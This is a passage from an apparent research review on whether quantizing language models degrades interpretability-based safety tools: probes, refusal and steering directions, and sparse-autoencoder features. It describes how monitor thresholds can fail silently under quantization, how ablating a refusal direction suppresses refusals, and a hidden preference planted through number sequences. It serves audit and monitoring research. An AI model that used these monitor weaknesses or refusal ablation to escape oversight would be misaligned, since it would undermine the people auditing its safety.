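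Real rounding errors are not random in this way. Khatri found that bf16 noise was larger in the directions along which the activations varied most (a rank correlation of 0.88), and a probe may well use those directions. Probes therefore stay accurate largely because the classes are far apart. In the same experiment, changing the batch size in bf16 flipped 0.14% of probe verdicts but 2.1% of the model's next-token choices. The model's top two tokens are often almost tied, while most prompts were well away from the probe's threshold.

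The random-error calculation leaves out error that prompts share. A quantizer rounds the weights once, and every prompt then passes through the same rounded weights, so part of the resulting error can be the same for every prompt. That part shifts all the scores together and doesn't average out over a test set.

### What a stable AUC can hide

If quantization lowers every probe score by the same amount, AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) calls this shift translation. However, a threshold set before quantization will now be too high.

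Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, averaging 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2 catches 84% of the harmful prompts, and the AUC is 0.92. If every score drops by 2, the AUC is still 0.92, but the same threshold catches only 50% of the harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0 brings that back to 84%.

Attenuation is a different failure, in which quantization shrinks the signal that separates the classes but leaves the other variation in the score as large as before. If the gap between the averages in the example shrinks from 4 to 2 and the standard deviation remains 2, AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. Moving the threshold can't restore the old accuracy, because even the best threshold classifies only 69% of prompts correctly, down from 84%.

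Varshney built both failures into artificial data with 1,200 examples and 64 dimensions:

| Change to the activations | AUC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| Large translation | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% |
| Signal shrunk to 0.6 of its size | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Signal shrunk to 0.3 of its size | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% |

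The translation changed AUC by 0.0000 but left accuracy not far above chance. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to translation but only 17% to 37% of that lost to attenuation. Training a new probe restored accuracy to about 73% in all of these cases, because the new probe could give more weight to the shrunken signal. Correcting attenuation therefore requires retraining the probe, using labelled examples and activations from the quantized model.

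Varshney recommends telling the two failures apart by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a straight line that predicts the quantized scores from the original ones. A slope of 1 with a constant offset indicates translation, and a slope below 1 indicates attenuation. In the 0.6 case, the slope was 0.69. The scatter around the line also matters, because shrinking every score by the same factor would not change their order. The test needs no labels but does need some full-precision runs.

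Varshney constructed these changes by hand, so they show what can happen to a monitor but not how often it happens. The same paper has one related measurement from a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Simulated 4-bit rounding reduced the size of activations along the refusal direction to 0.93 of the original on average, and 8-bit rounding left it at 1.01. The 4-bit drop could be attenuation, though much milder than in the artificial cases, or it could be a translation, since the measurement compares only sizes.

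In Duan's benchmark of frozen monitors, quantization barely changed the ranking of prompts, but that doesn't show whether a company could keep its old threshold. Even recall at a 1% false-positive rate can miss a uniform shift in scores if the researcher sets a new threshold on the quantized model's scores. A more direct test is to keep the probe and threshold fixed and count the errors.

### A test with the threshold fixed

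An independent researcher preregistered such a test in August 2026. It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with weights rounded to 8, 4 and 3 bits by simulated round-to-nearest quantization. The researcher replayed the same conversations through every version, so differences in wording could not affect the result.

The researcher trained three kinds of probe on bf16 activations from one layer and then froze them. The exit probe predicted whether the model would use a tool that ended the conversation. The distress probe separated conversations that another language model had rated high for expressed frustration from those it had rated low. The control probe identified the task under discussion, which is unrelated to distress. If all three probes got worse, that would suggest general damage to the model, while a decline in only the distress probe would suggest damage specific to what that probe measures.

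The main test found no significant change at 8 or 4 bits. The exit probe's accuracy changed by −0.1 percentage points at 8 bits and +0.4 at 4 bits. For the distress probe, the preregistered measure was its change in accuracy minus the control probe's, which came to +0.1 and +1.0 points. AUC hardly moved either:

| Probe | bf16 | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
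| Distress | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Control | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Accuracy and AUC both stayed flat at 8 and 4 bits, so a large translation or a large attenuation is unlikely at either precision. A small translation occurred at 4 bits, where the average activation on identical text moved along the distress direction, but no more than along some random directions and not enough to lower the probe's accuracy.

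At 3 bits, the exit probe's accuracy fell by 15 points while its AUC fell by only 0.05, which suggests that most of the damage was translation. This is a real-network case of Varshney's artificial example, although few people would deploy this model, since its perplexity had risen from 18 to 511. On the same model, the control probe worked as well as before while the distress probe lost about 0.10 AUC, so an auditor who had checked only an easy topic probe would have missed the problem.

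The null result is limited to one 4-billion-parameter model, one layer and a simulated quantizer. The smallest accuracy change the experiment could reliably detect was 1.2 to 5 points, depending on the comparison, so it doesn't rule out a loss of about one point. The frustration labels are also uncertain, because the rating model's scores correlated only moderately with a second model's (0.585). The result also covers only fixed text. Quantizing to 4 bits did change the model's own conversations, which expressed more frustration.

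### Danger recognition with a refitted tool

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) tests how well a model's activations distinguish 313 dangerous prompts from 320 harmless ones with alarming wording at bf16, INT8 and NF4. It uses the Jacobian lens, which converts an activation into a ranked list of words the model could be about to use. For each prompt, the paper counts how many of the top 100 words at every layer are on a fixed list of safety terms such as "illegal" and "cannot". It then uses AUC to measure how reliably dangerous prompts produce higher counts than harmless ones.

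They refitted the lens for each version of each model, so the results don't show whether a tool fitted at bf16 would still work.

| Model | AUC at bf16 | Change at INT8 | Change at NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | +0.001 | −0.041 |
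| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | +0.011 | +0.086 |

INT8 made almost no difference, and NF4 made little in the four larger models with working refusals. Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 0.041 under NF4, the clearest sign in any of these studies that 4-bit rounding can make safety information harder to read. But Prosvirnin and colleagues report this drop as a single point estimate without a confidence interval, and their intervals for the bf16 scores come from resampling prompts, which leaves out variation from refitting the lens. The model's answers also didn't become more harmful. An automatic grader marked 20.4% of its responses to the dangerous prompts as harmful at bf16 and 18.8% at NF4.

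The last model's AUC gain of 0.086 is harder to interpret. *Silent Alarm* suggests that 4-bit rounding partly undid the edit that had removed the refusal direction, and reports that refusals partly came back. Its own results don't support the claim about refusals. The model refused none of the dangerous prompts at either bf16 or NF4, and the share of harmful answers fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%. The higher AUC is also based on few safety terms. Each dangerous prompt produced a total of about 15 across all layers in the NF4 version of this model, compared with 364 in the NF4 version of the ordinary Qwen3-4B.

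## Do feature directions and steering vectors move?

Researchers can steer a model by adding feature directions to its activations or removing them. In the models tested so far, directions found at 8 bits are nearly identical to those found at full precision. Directions found at 4 bits usually differ from the full-precision ones by 5 to 20 degrees, though part of that difference may be sampling noise, and steering with them still works about as well.

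### Finding a direction and comparing two of them

The usual way to find a refusal direction, subtracting one average activation from another, is the difference-in-means method. With *n* harmful and *n* harmless prompts, and **h** for a prompt's activation at one layer and token position, the direction is

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{harmless}}$$

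Directional ablation removes the direction by subtracting from each activation its component along **r**.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, if activations had only two coordinates, and harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). If quantization moved the averages to (3.1, 1.3) and (1.1, 1.1), the direction would become (2, 0.2). The cosine between the two directions is 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees. The first coordinate rose by 0.1 in both groups, so that change cancelled in the subtraction. Only error that differs between the groups can turn the direction.

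Chhabra and Khalili (2025) made this comparison for two chat models in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find a refusal direction separately in each original model and each compressed version, and another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the best layer and token position. They compressed the models with two quantization methods and with pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

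| Model | LLM.int8() | AWQ | Pruned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.73 to 0.90 |

The best layer and position stayed the same in all four quantized models. Ablating the new direction made the quantized models comply with far more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models keep the original refusal mechanism, and give this as the reason quantization harms safety less than pruning does.

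The contrast with pruning is probably smaller than it looks in the table. In four of the five pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or token position, so the cosine compares vectors from different places in the network. The one pruned model that kept both had the highest cosine of the five, 0.90. It is also unclear whether the AWQ results are for 4-bit models. The paper gives a compression rate of 50% for every method, which would mean 8 bits for a 16-bit model, but people normally use AWQ at 4 bits.

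### How closely should two estimates agree?

Even a cosine of 0.996 is hard to judge without knowing how well two estimates agree when nothing has changed. Varshney makes this objection and derives the expected agreement.

Suppose activations on harmful prompts scatter around one mean and activations on harmless prompts around another, with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions. The true direction is the difference between the means, and its length is δ. Now split the prompts into two halves and compute a direction from each half. Each average uses *n*/2 prompts, so it has a variance of 2σ²/*n* per dimension, and the difference between two averages has 4σ²/*n*. Over all *d* dimensions, the noise adds 4*d*σ²/*n* to the expected squared length of each estimate, which becomes δ² + 4*d*σ²/*n*. The two halves share no prompts, so their noise is independent, and the expected dot product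 is just δ². Dividing gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}, \quad \rho = \frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

This is the noise floor for the cosine. The formula is a version of a century-old result about test reliability, and in Varshney's simulations it was off by at most 0.0015. Earlier comparisons of compressed models lacked a value for ρ, the separation between the two groups. Varshney measured it at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions, and found values from 33 to 61, or 0.84 to 1.57 standard deviations per dimension (ρ/√*d*).

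With 89 prompts per group and the largest separation, 1.565 per dimension, κ is 89 × 1.565², or about 218. The expected cosine is then 1/(1 + 4/218), or 0.982. Two halves of the same data, run through the same unquantized model, give directions about 11 degrees apart. The floor depends heavily on the number of prompts and on the layer:

| Prompts per group | Floor at the best-separated layer (1.565) | Floor at the worst-separated layer (0.839) |
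|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.951 | 0.849 |
| 89 | 0.982 | 0.940 |
| 128 | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| 256 | 0.994 | 0.978 |
| 512 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

Real steering vectors also become more stable as the sample grows. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors computed from random subsets of a set of 500 activation pairs with the vector from all 500. The cosine similarity generally rose with subset size, but much faster on some datasets than on others, so the sample size needed varies by concept.

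Chhabra and Khalili report *n* as 128 prompts per group, so the floor for their published 0.996 can be estimated. Varshney mistakenly says they omit *n* and argues that nobody can interpret the figure without it. For Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the floor is 0.967 if its total separation ρ equals Qwen's best value, and 0.987 if its separation per dimension equals Qwen's best instead. The reported 0.996 is above both, so it is better evidence than Varshney allows, although both floors use a separation taken from a much smaller model.

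A cosine above the floor doesn't rule out a small rotation. Because Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompts for both versions of each model, the two directions shared most of their sampling noise. So without any rotation, the cosine should have been well above the floor and close to 1.

### A test for real rotation

Using the same prompts creates another problem. The quantized activation for prompt *x* is **h**(*x*) + **D**(*x*), where **D** is the quantization error. Any part of **D** that is the same for every prompt cancels when the averages are subtracted, as in the two-coordinate example. The part that varies randomly between prompts doesn't cancel completely. It adds noise to the estimate of the quantized model's direction, which lowers the cosine even if the underlying direction has not turned.

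The right comparison is therefore the split-half cosine inside the quantized model, because it includes this extra noise. Varshney computed it for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by splitting the 89 prompts per group at random 200 times:

| | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the fp16 direction | 0.9999 | 0.9647 |
| Angle to the fp16 direction | 0.8° | 15° |
| Split-half cosine in the quantized model | 0.9827 | 0.9803 |
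| Split-half cosine in the fp16 model | 0.9825 | 0.9825 |
| Size of the weight error relative to the weights | 0.6% | 10.7% |

Varshney counts a direction as rotated if its cosine with the original is more than two standard deviations below the split-half cosine. At INT4, the standard deviation was 0.0052, so the threshold was 0.9699. The measured cosine was 0.9647, so the direction counts as rotated. Extra noise explains little of the gap, since the split-half cosine was only 0.002 lower at INT4 than at fp16.

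At INT8 the test detected no movement. Varshney doesn't claim that the vector was preserved, because the test can't detect a drop of less than about 0.01 below the split-half cosine. But the INT8 and fp16 vectors were less than one degree apart, so they are interchangeable in practice.

The rule misses small rotations but rarely detects one that isn't there, because a comparison on the same prompts shares most of its sampling noise, while two separate halves share none. The main limits are that the experiment covers only one concept in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that it simulates weight-only quantization instead of running a deployed 4-bit build.

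### What a rotation costs

Some geometry helps to judge whether 15 degrees matters. If a researcher finds a direction at full precision and uses it on a quantized copy of the model, the copy's own direction may differ from it by an angle θ. Adding the old vector then moves the activation along the new direction by cos θ times the intended amount, and perpendicular to it by sin θ times that amount. Ablating the old direction instead leaves a fraction sin²θ of the signal along the new one.

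| Cosine | Angle | Push along the new direction | Sideways push | Signal left after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | 5° | 99.6% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.965 | 15° | 96.5% | 26% | 7% |
| 0.945 | 19° | 94.5% | 33% | 11% |

The loss of strength is minor, and slightly stronger steering makes up for it. The sideways push is harder to assess because its effect depends on what else the model represents in that direction. Researchers can't determine that effect from geometry, so they have to steer quantized models and measure the results.

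### Steering with refitted vectors

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at fp16, INT8 and NF4. They computed separate difference-in-means vectors for each version of a model, using the same pairs of contrasting texts for every version. One set of pairs contrasted positive and negative sentiment, and the other contrasted long and short reasoning. They repeated everything with five fresh samples of pairs and test items.

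The INT8 vectors had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with the fp16 vectors, and the NF4 vectors had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest NF4 values (0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma-2-9B the highest (0.988 to 0.990). Bhandari and Wade attribute the lower NF4 cosines to quantization noise in the activations, but they did not run a split-half comparison within each quantized model. Some of the difference could therefore be true rotation, as in Varshney's test.

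Steering usually makes a model slightly worse at other tasks, and Bhandari and Wade tested whether quantization increases that loss. They chose the steering strength separately for each version so that the change in sentiment was equally large, usually half of the maximum at fp16. They measured how much accuracy the model lost on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. If steering takes an fp16 model from 90% to 87% and its NF4 copy from 86% to 82%, the losses are 3 and 4 points, so the extra loss under NF4 is 1 point. A negative extra loss means that steering reduces accuracy less in the quantized model.

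| Model | Unsteered accuracy, fp16 / INT8 / NF4 | Extra cost at INT8, points (90% interval) | Extra cost at NF4, points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% / 90.6% / 87.7% | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% / 87.4% / 84.2% | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 54.5% / 48.0% / 36.5% | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
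| Gemma-2-9B | 81.7% / 82.4% / 76.7% | not measured | not measured |
| Three models pooled | | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to call two penalties equivalent if the whole 90% interval for their difference was within 3 points of zero. The pooled INT8 result meets this standard, and the NF4 result is inconclusive. Both are provisional because the sentiment results cover only three of the 12 planned combinations of model and behaviour.

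Mistral shows that the extra accuracy loss from steering under quantization can mislead when read alone. Steering seems to lower its accuracy by 8 points less under NF4, but NF4 had already lowered that accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, so the model had less accuracy to lose. A second set of runs showed the same drop from NF4. Quantizing this model to 4 bits did more damage than steering it.

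The steering strength needed for the same sentiment effect in the quantized models was 0.74 to 1.12 times the fp16 value, with no consistent trend. A 19-degree rotation reduces a vector's component along its original direction by only 5%, much less than this variation, so a researcher who moves to a quantized model should retune the strength regardless of the rotation.

Retuning matters most where steering fails abruptly. When Bhandari and Wade steered the models towards shorter reasoning, the output shrank by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, and then collapsed to empty answers. When they steered towards longer reasoning, the output grew gradually until the models stopped finishing their answers. Mistral worked reliably only at strengths between −4 and +4, while Qwen tolerated −40 to +40. Quantization left the general relationship between steering strength and output length, and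 the points of collapse, largely unchanged.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied, in larger models, how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question shifts its answer to another. For example, answering that chess is a sport may change its answer to whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong subtracted the activation after "No" from the activation after "Yes", averaged this difference over many questions to get a direction, and ablated that direction across a band of layers. In 19 instruction-tuned models, at most 15% of the effect remained, compared with 75% or more after ablating a random direction.

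Armstrong ran five of these models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, in both bf16 and NF4. The share of the effect left after ablation differed by at most 3 percentage points between the two formats. Armstrong also used the angle between two questions' directions to predict how strongly one answer would affect the other, and the rank correlation for these predictions changed by up to 0.09. The direction therefore plays the same causal role at 4 bits, even if finer geometric details shift a little. Armstrong ran the two largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, only in NF4, so applying those results to the unquantized versions relies on the comparison in the five smaller models.

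### Using the original vector on a quantized model

A company might find a vector at full precision and keep using it after quantizing the model. Bhandari and Wade left this case for later work. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested it for vectors that make text less toxic, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments to find vectors for Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, both without instruction tuning. Makarov tested both the plain difference-in-means vector and clustered maps, which group similar activations and push each token in a direction that depends on the groups nearest to it.

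NF4 turned the plain vector by 5 to 7 degrees (cosines of 0.993 to 0.996), while INT8 left the cosine at 0.9998 or higher. Makarov also measured how far the vector's tip moved, which takes length into account. Under NF4 it moved by 11% to 13% of the vector's length, two to four times as far as when Makarov refitted the vector at full precision on random 80% subsets of the data or with new random seeds for the clustering.

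Subsets of the same data overlap, however, so comparing them understates how much a vector depends on its sample. If the average of *N* points has variance *v*/*N*, an 80% subset differs from the full sample with variance 0.25*v*/*N*, while two independent samples differ with variance 2*v*/*N*, which is eight times the variance, or about 2.8 times the distance. The NF4 shift was between 0.7 and 1.5 times this larger distance, so switching to NF4 moved the vector about as far as collecting a new set of comments would have.

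In the steering test, each model continued 3,000 prompts that tended to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scored the continuations. At the highest strength, Makarov's best clustered map reduced toxicity by 88% to 92% under both INT8 and NF4, compared with the same quantized model without steering. On NF4, the reduction was in this range whether the map was carried over from full precision or refitted on the quantized model.

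Makarov compared carried-over and refitted versions of four methods on NF4, at three strengths in each model. For three of the methods, including the plain vector, no difference in toxicity was significant after correction for 24 comparisons. For the plain vector, the 95% intervals exclude an increase of more than 14% in the toxicity that remains after steering. At the highest strength, the mean toxicity score after steering was 0.025 for Gemma and 0.050 for Granite, compared with 0.167 and 0.213 without steering, so the largest plausible increases are about 0.004 and 0.007. For the fourth method, a clustered map that is unstable even at full precision, the refitted version left more toxicity than the carried-over one in four of six comparisons.

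Without steering, NF4 quantization raised toxicity by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma, though only the Granite increase was significant after correction. A company could therefore see more toxic text after quantizing even if the steering vector works as well as before.

These results cover only one behaviour in small models, and the main classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that supplied the vectors. Varshney ran a similar test for refusal with 45,000 responses but withheld the rates. An automatic phrase-matcher had labelled the responses, and nobody had checked its labels against human judgment. Varshney reports only that ablating the full-precision refusal direction strongly suppressed refusals at every bit width tested. The effect is too large for labelling errors to explain, but it does not show whether ablation works equally well at each precision.

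### Similar directions, different behaviour

These results support transferring a direction between a model and its quantized copy, but not assuming that the two behave alike. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a difference in means cancels any shift that both groups share, so the translation and attenuation that can spoil a probe's threshold may not affect the cosine similarity between two such directions. Refusal rates can fall while the refusal direction stays nearly parallel to the original. Conversely, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports 4-bit models whose activations moved along the refusal direction in settings where their behaviour didn't change.

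Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The sequences never mention pandas, yet the trained model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences. They tracked the direction given by the average difference between the trained and base models' activations at layer 14.

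They then quantized the models with HQQ, a method that needs no calibration text. At 8 bits, the direction's cosine with the original was 0.998 and the preference hardly changed. At 4 bits, the cosine was roughly 0.9 and the probability of answering "panda" rose by 12 to 16 percentage points. Random noise of the same size as HQQ's rounding errors preserved the direction about equally well but lowered the probability by 1 to 22 points. NF4, whose rounding errors were within 4% of HQQ's in size, lowered the probability to between 28% and 30%.

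A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, a larger angle than in any of the other 4-bit comparisons. HQQ and random noise moved the behaviour in opposite directions at about the same cosine, so no one could have predicted the change from the cosine. The effect may also be unusual, because when Masud and Shefa trained the model on text that openly praised pandas, the preference stayed nearly constant under NF4 and rose only slightly under HQQ. They tested one preference in one model, with two training runs of each kind.

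An auditor who finds a direction in a 4-bit copy can reasonably expect a very similar one in the original, and can expect ablation or steering to work there after retuning the strength. But the auditor has to test the original to measure how often it refuses or names a panda.

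## Do neurons and sparse-autoencoder features survive rounding?

Probes and steering vectors usually use directions that carry a strong signal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits the same activations into thousands of features, many of them weak, and rounding distorts the weak ones first. In the two small models with published tests, about 99% of features keep their activity pattern at 8 bits, but only 51% to 62% do at 6 bits. There appears to be no such test on a deployed 4-bit format such as NF4.

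### The frozen-SAE test

Duan ran the same text through an fp16 model and its quantized copies, then passed all the activations through one SAE trained on the original model. This gives each feature a list of values for each model, one per token. The Pearson correlation between two lists is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For example, if a feature has the values 0, 4, 0, 2 on four tokens in the original and 0, 3, 1, 2 in the copy, the correlation is 0.94.

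Duan counted only active features, meaning those that respond to more than 0.1% of tokens at fp16. Pythia-70M had 5,688 and Gemma-2-2B had 7,144. A feature survives if its correlation is above 0.9, is degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if it is below 0.5.

| Bits | Pythia: survived / damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: survived / damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
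| 8 | 98.3% / 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% / 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% / 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% / 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% / 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% / 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% / 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% / 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% / 37.7% | +371.1% | 12.4% / 54.7% | +46.1% |

Down to 6 bits, nearly all the features that fail to survive are only degraded. To see what that means, suppose quantization adds independent noise to a feature, and let *s* be the noise's standard deviation divided by the feature's own. The correlation is then

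$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to noise about 48% as large as the feature's normal variation, and 0.5 to noise about 173% as large. A degraded feature therefore still tends to respond to the same text, but its value on any one token is unreliable. Correlation also ignores scale, so a feature that shrank by half on every token would count as fully intact.

These drops are much larger than the one Yeung found after switching GPT-2 small from fp32 to bf16. The choice of text made little difference, with survival in the 6-bit Pythia model ranging from 63.0% to 64.4% across three random samples.

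### Better perplexity, blurrier features

The 7-bit version of Gemma predicted text better than the original, even though 18.7% of its active features had degraded. Duan repeated the perplexity measurement on five samples of text, and it improved by 6.3% to 6.7% each time. With a longer context, the 6-bit version also had 3.5% lower perplexity than the original, although barely half of its features survived. Someone choosing a bit width by perplexity alone would prefer 7 bits to 8 and would not see that the features had changed.

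However, Gemma did surprisingly badly even before quantization. Its perplexity was 459 in the main test and 46 with the longer context, compared with 68 for Pythia-70M, a model about 30 times smaller. The two models use different tokenizers, which makes their scores hard to compare, but a gap this large is suspicious. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured 410 for the same Gemma model and suggested that short context might be part of the reason. Yet their Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7, so something else may be wrong with how these experiments ran Gemma. A model that starts at 459 could improve after quantization for reasons that don't apply to one that works normally. Duan's feature measurements used the same short blocks of text, so the survival rates for Gemma may be unusual as well.

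### Strong features survive

The best single predictor of survival is a feature's peak activation, the highest value it reaches at full precision. In the 6-bit models, 13% of Pythia features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 96% in the highest quarter. For Gemma, the figures were 5% and 92%. A simple classifier using four full-precision statistics, including peak activation and how often a feature is active, predicted survival with an AUC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma.

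This may be because the same amount of rounding noise, under the noise formula, lowers the correlation more for features whose values vary less. If rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, a feature whose values have a standard deviation of 4 keeps a correlation of 0.97 with its original values, while one with a standard deviation of 1.5 drops to 0.83. An auditor can therefore estimate which features are at risk before quantizing the model.

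Duan found that rare features survived rounding slightly better than common ones with similar activation strength. Borobia and colleagues found a much larger difference after pruning. When they set the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights to zero and trained new SAEs, 76% of the rarest fifth of features reappeared, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

Duan also compared 6-bit rounding with pruning, removing 16% to 18% of the weights so that perplexity rose about as much as it did with rounding. On Gemma, 48.7% of features failed to survive rounding and 61.4% failed to survive pruning. If these two sets were unrelated, about 37% of the features in at least one set would be in both. The actual overlap was 79%, almost the maximum possible for sets of these sizes, so nearly every feature that failed to survive rounding also failed to survive pruning. On Pythia the overlap was 86%.

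Some features are fragile under any disturbance, so their loss is less alarming. Yeung found that weakly active features were also less likely to reappear when an SAE was retrained on the same data with a different random seed. Another SAE of the original model may therefore have missed some of the features that quantization blurs, though nobody has checked this for Duan's features.

### Do the numbers apply to real 4-bit models?

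Duan's 4-bit result, in which 12% of Gemma's features survived, should not be generalized to NF4, GPTQ or AWQ. The simulated quantizer used one scale per output channel instead of one per small group of weights, and it raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%, which few people would accept in a deployed model.

A rough calculation suggests that rounding weights in groups of 64 reduces the typical 4-bit error from about 15% of a standard deviation to 11%. It assumes that weights follow a bell curve, so that the largest of 2,304 weights is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero and the largest of 64 only about 2.6. Real weights have more outliers than a bell curve, and Duan's published comparison of original and rounded weights implies an error of about 20% at 4 bits and 9% at 5 bits. A 4-bit model with groups of 64 may therefore have errors closer in size to those of Duan's 5-bit model,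 where 28% of Gemma's features survived. Most features would still be lost, but the size of the weight errors is only a crude guide to survival, especially for GPTQ.

The survival rate also depends on the threshold. For the 6-bit Pythia model, it was 80% at a threshold of 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95. The layer matters even more, so a single survival rate can't describe a whole model. At layer 2 of the same model, 99.95% of features survived, compared with 62% at layer 4. At 5 bits, the figures were 95% and 38%. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from errors building up from layer to layer and how much from each layer having its own SAE.

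A change in correlation also doesn't show that a feature's effect on the model has changed. A causal test would remove or amplify the same feature in both models and compare their outputs, which Duan leaves for future work. Borobia and colleagues tried something similar with pruning and found that removing well-preserved features changed a model's output almost exactly as much as removing poorly preserved ones, with differences of at most 1.2%. Their method weakens this evidence, because they removed a feature by replacing the whole activation with the SAE's imperfect copy of it, minus that feature. The errors in the copy are nearly the same whichever feature is missing, and they could account for most of the measured change.

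Yeung avoided this problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution from GPT-2's activations. The experiment matched features from one SAE with their closest counterparts in SAEs retrained on altered data, then compared how removing each feature changed the model's output. Among pairs with a correlation above 0.9, 95% had nearly the same effect when the alteration was tiny, but only 47% did when the training activations were stored in a crude 4-bit format.

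### Why reconstruction error looks better

The 2026 LessWrong post *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* reports a more optimistic result. It covers Gemma 3 4B and 12B in two real quantization formats, LLM.int8() and NF4, and measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the SAE fails to reproduce.

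| Model | FVU, bf16 / 8-bit / NF4 | Change in prediction loss, 8-bit / NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 / 0.0038 / 0.0038 | +0.6% / +2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 / 0.0041 / 0.0044 | −0.3% / +2.7% |

The SAEs, trained on the original models, reproduced the quantized models' activations almost as well as the originals'. Quantization had moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's own error, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) did not stay flat simply because the activations were unchanged. According to the post, developers can reuse their SAEs on quantized models.

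But FVU measures only how closely the SAE's output matches the quantized model's activation, not which features produced that output. Suppose quantization changes an activation from three units of feature A to two units of A and one of feature B. The SAE can reproduce both activations perfectly, with an FVU of zero each time, even though an auditor reading the features would see a different result. The post acknowledges that it didn't compare individual features.

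Yeung's experiments show that this gap matters in practice, though they compressed stored activations and left the model's weights alone. When storage went from fp16 to a careful 4-bit format, FVU rose only from 0.1355 to 0.1361, but the share of original features that a retrained SAE recovered fell from 61% to 38%. The features in the original SAE were much more stable, with 99.9% still correlated above 0.9. So the LessWrong result is compatible with intact features or with many blurred ones. The models' small losses at NF4 are encouraging, but the frozen-SAE test would have to be run on them to determine which is the case.

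Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, also found that SAEs trained on the original model remain useful, but the only compression they tested was pruning, and they left quantization to future work. They used a method called Wanda to remove half of the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. On the residual stream of the pruned Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The gap was larger on the outputs of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, where the original SAE explained 63% and the new one 75%.

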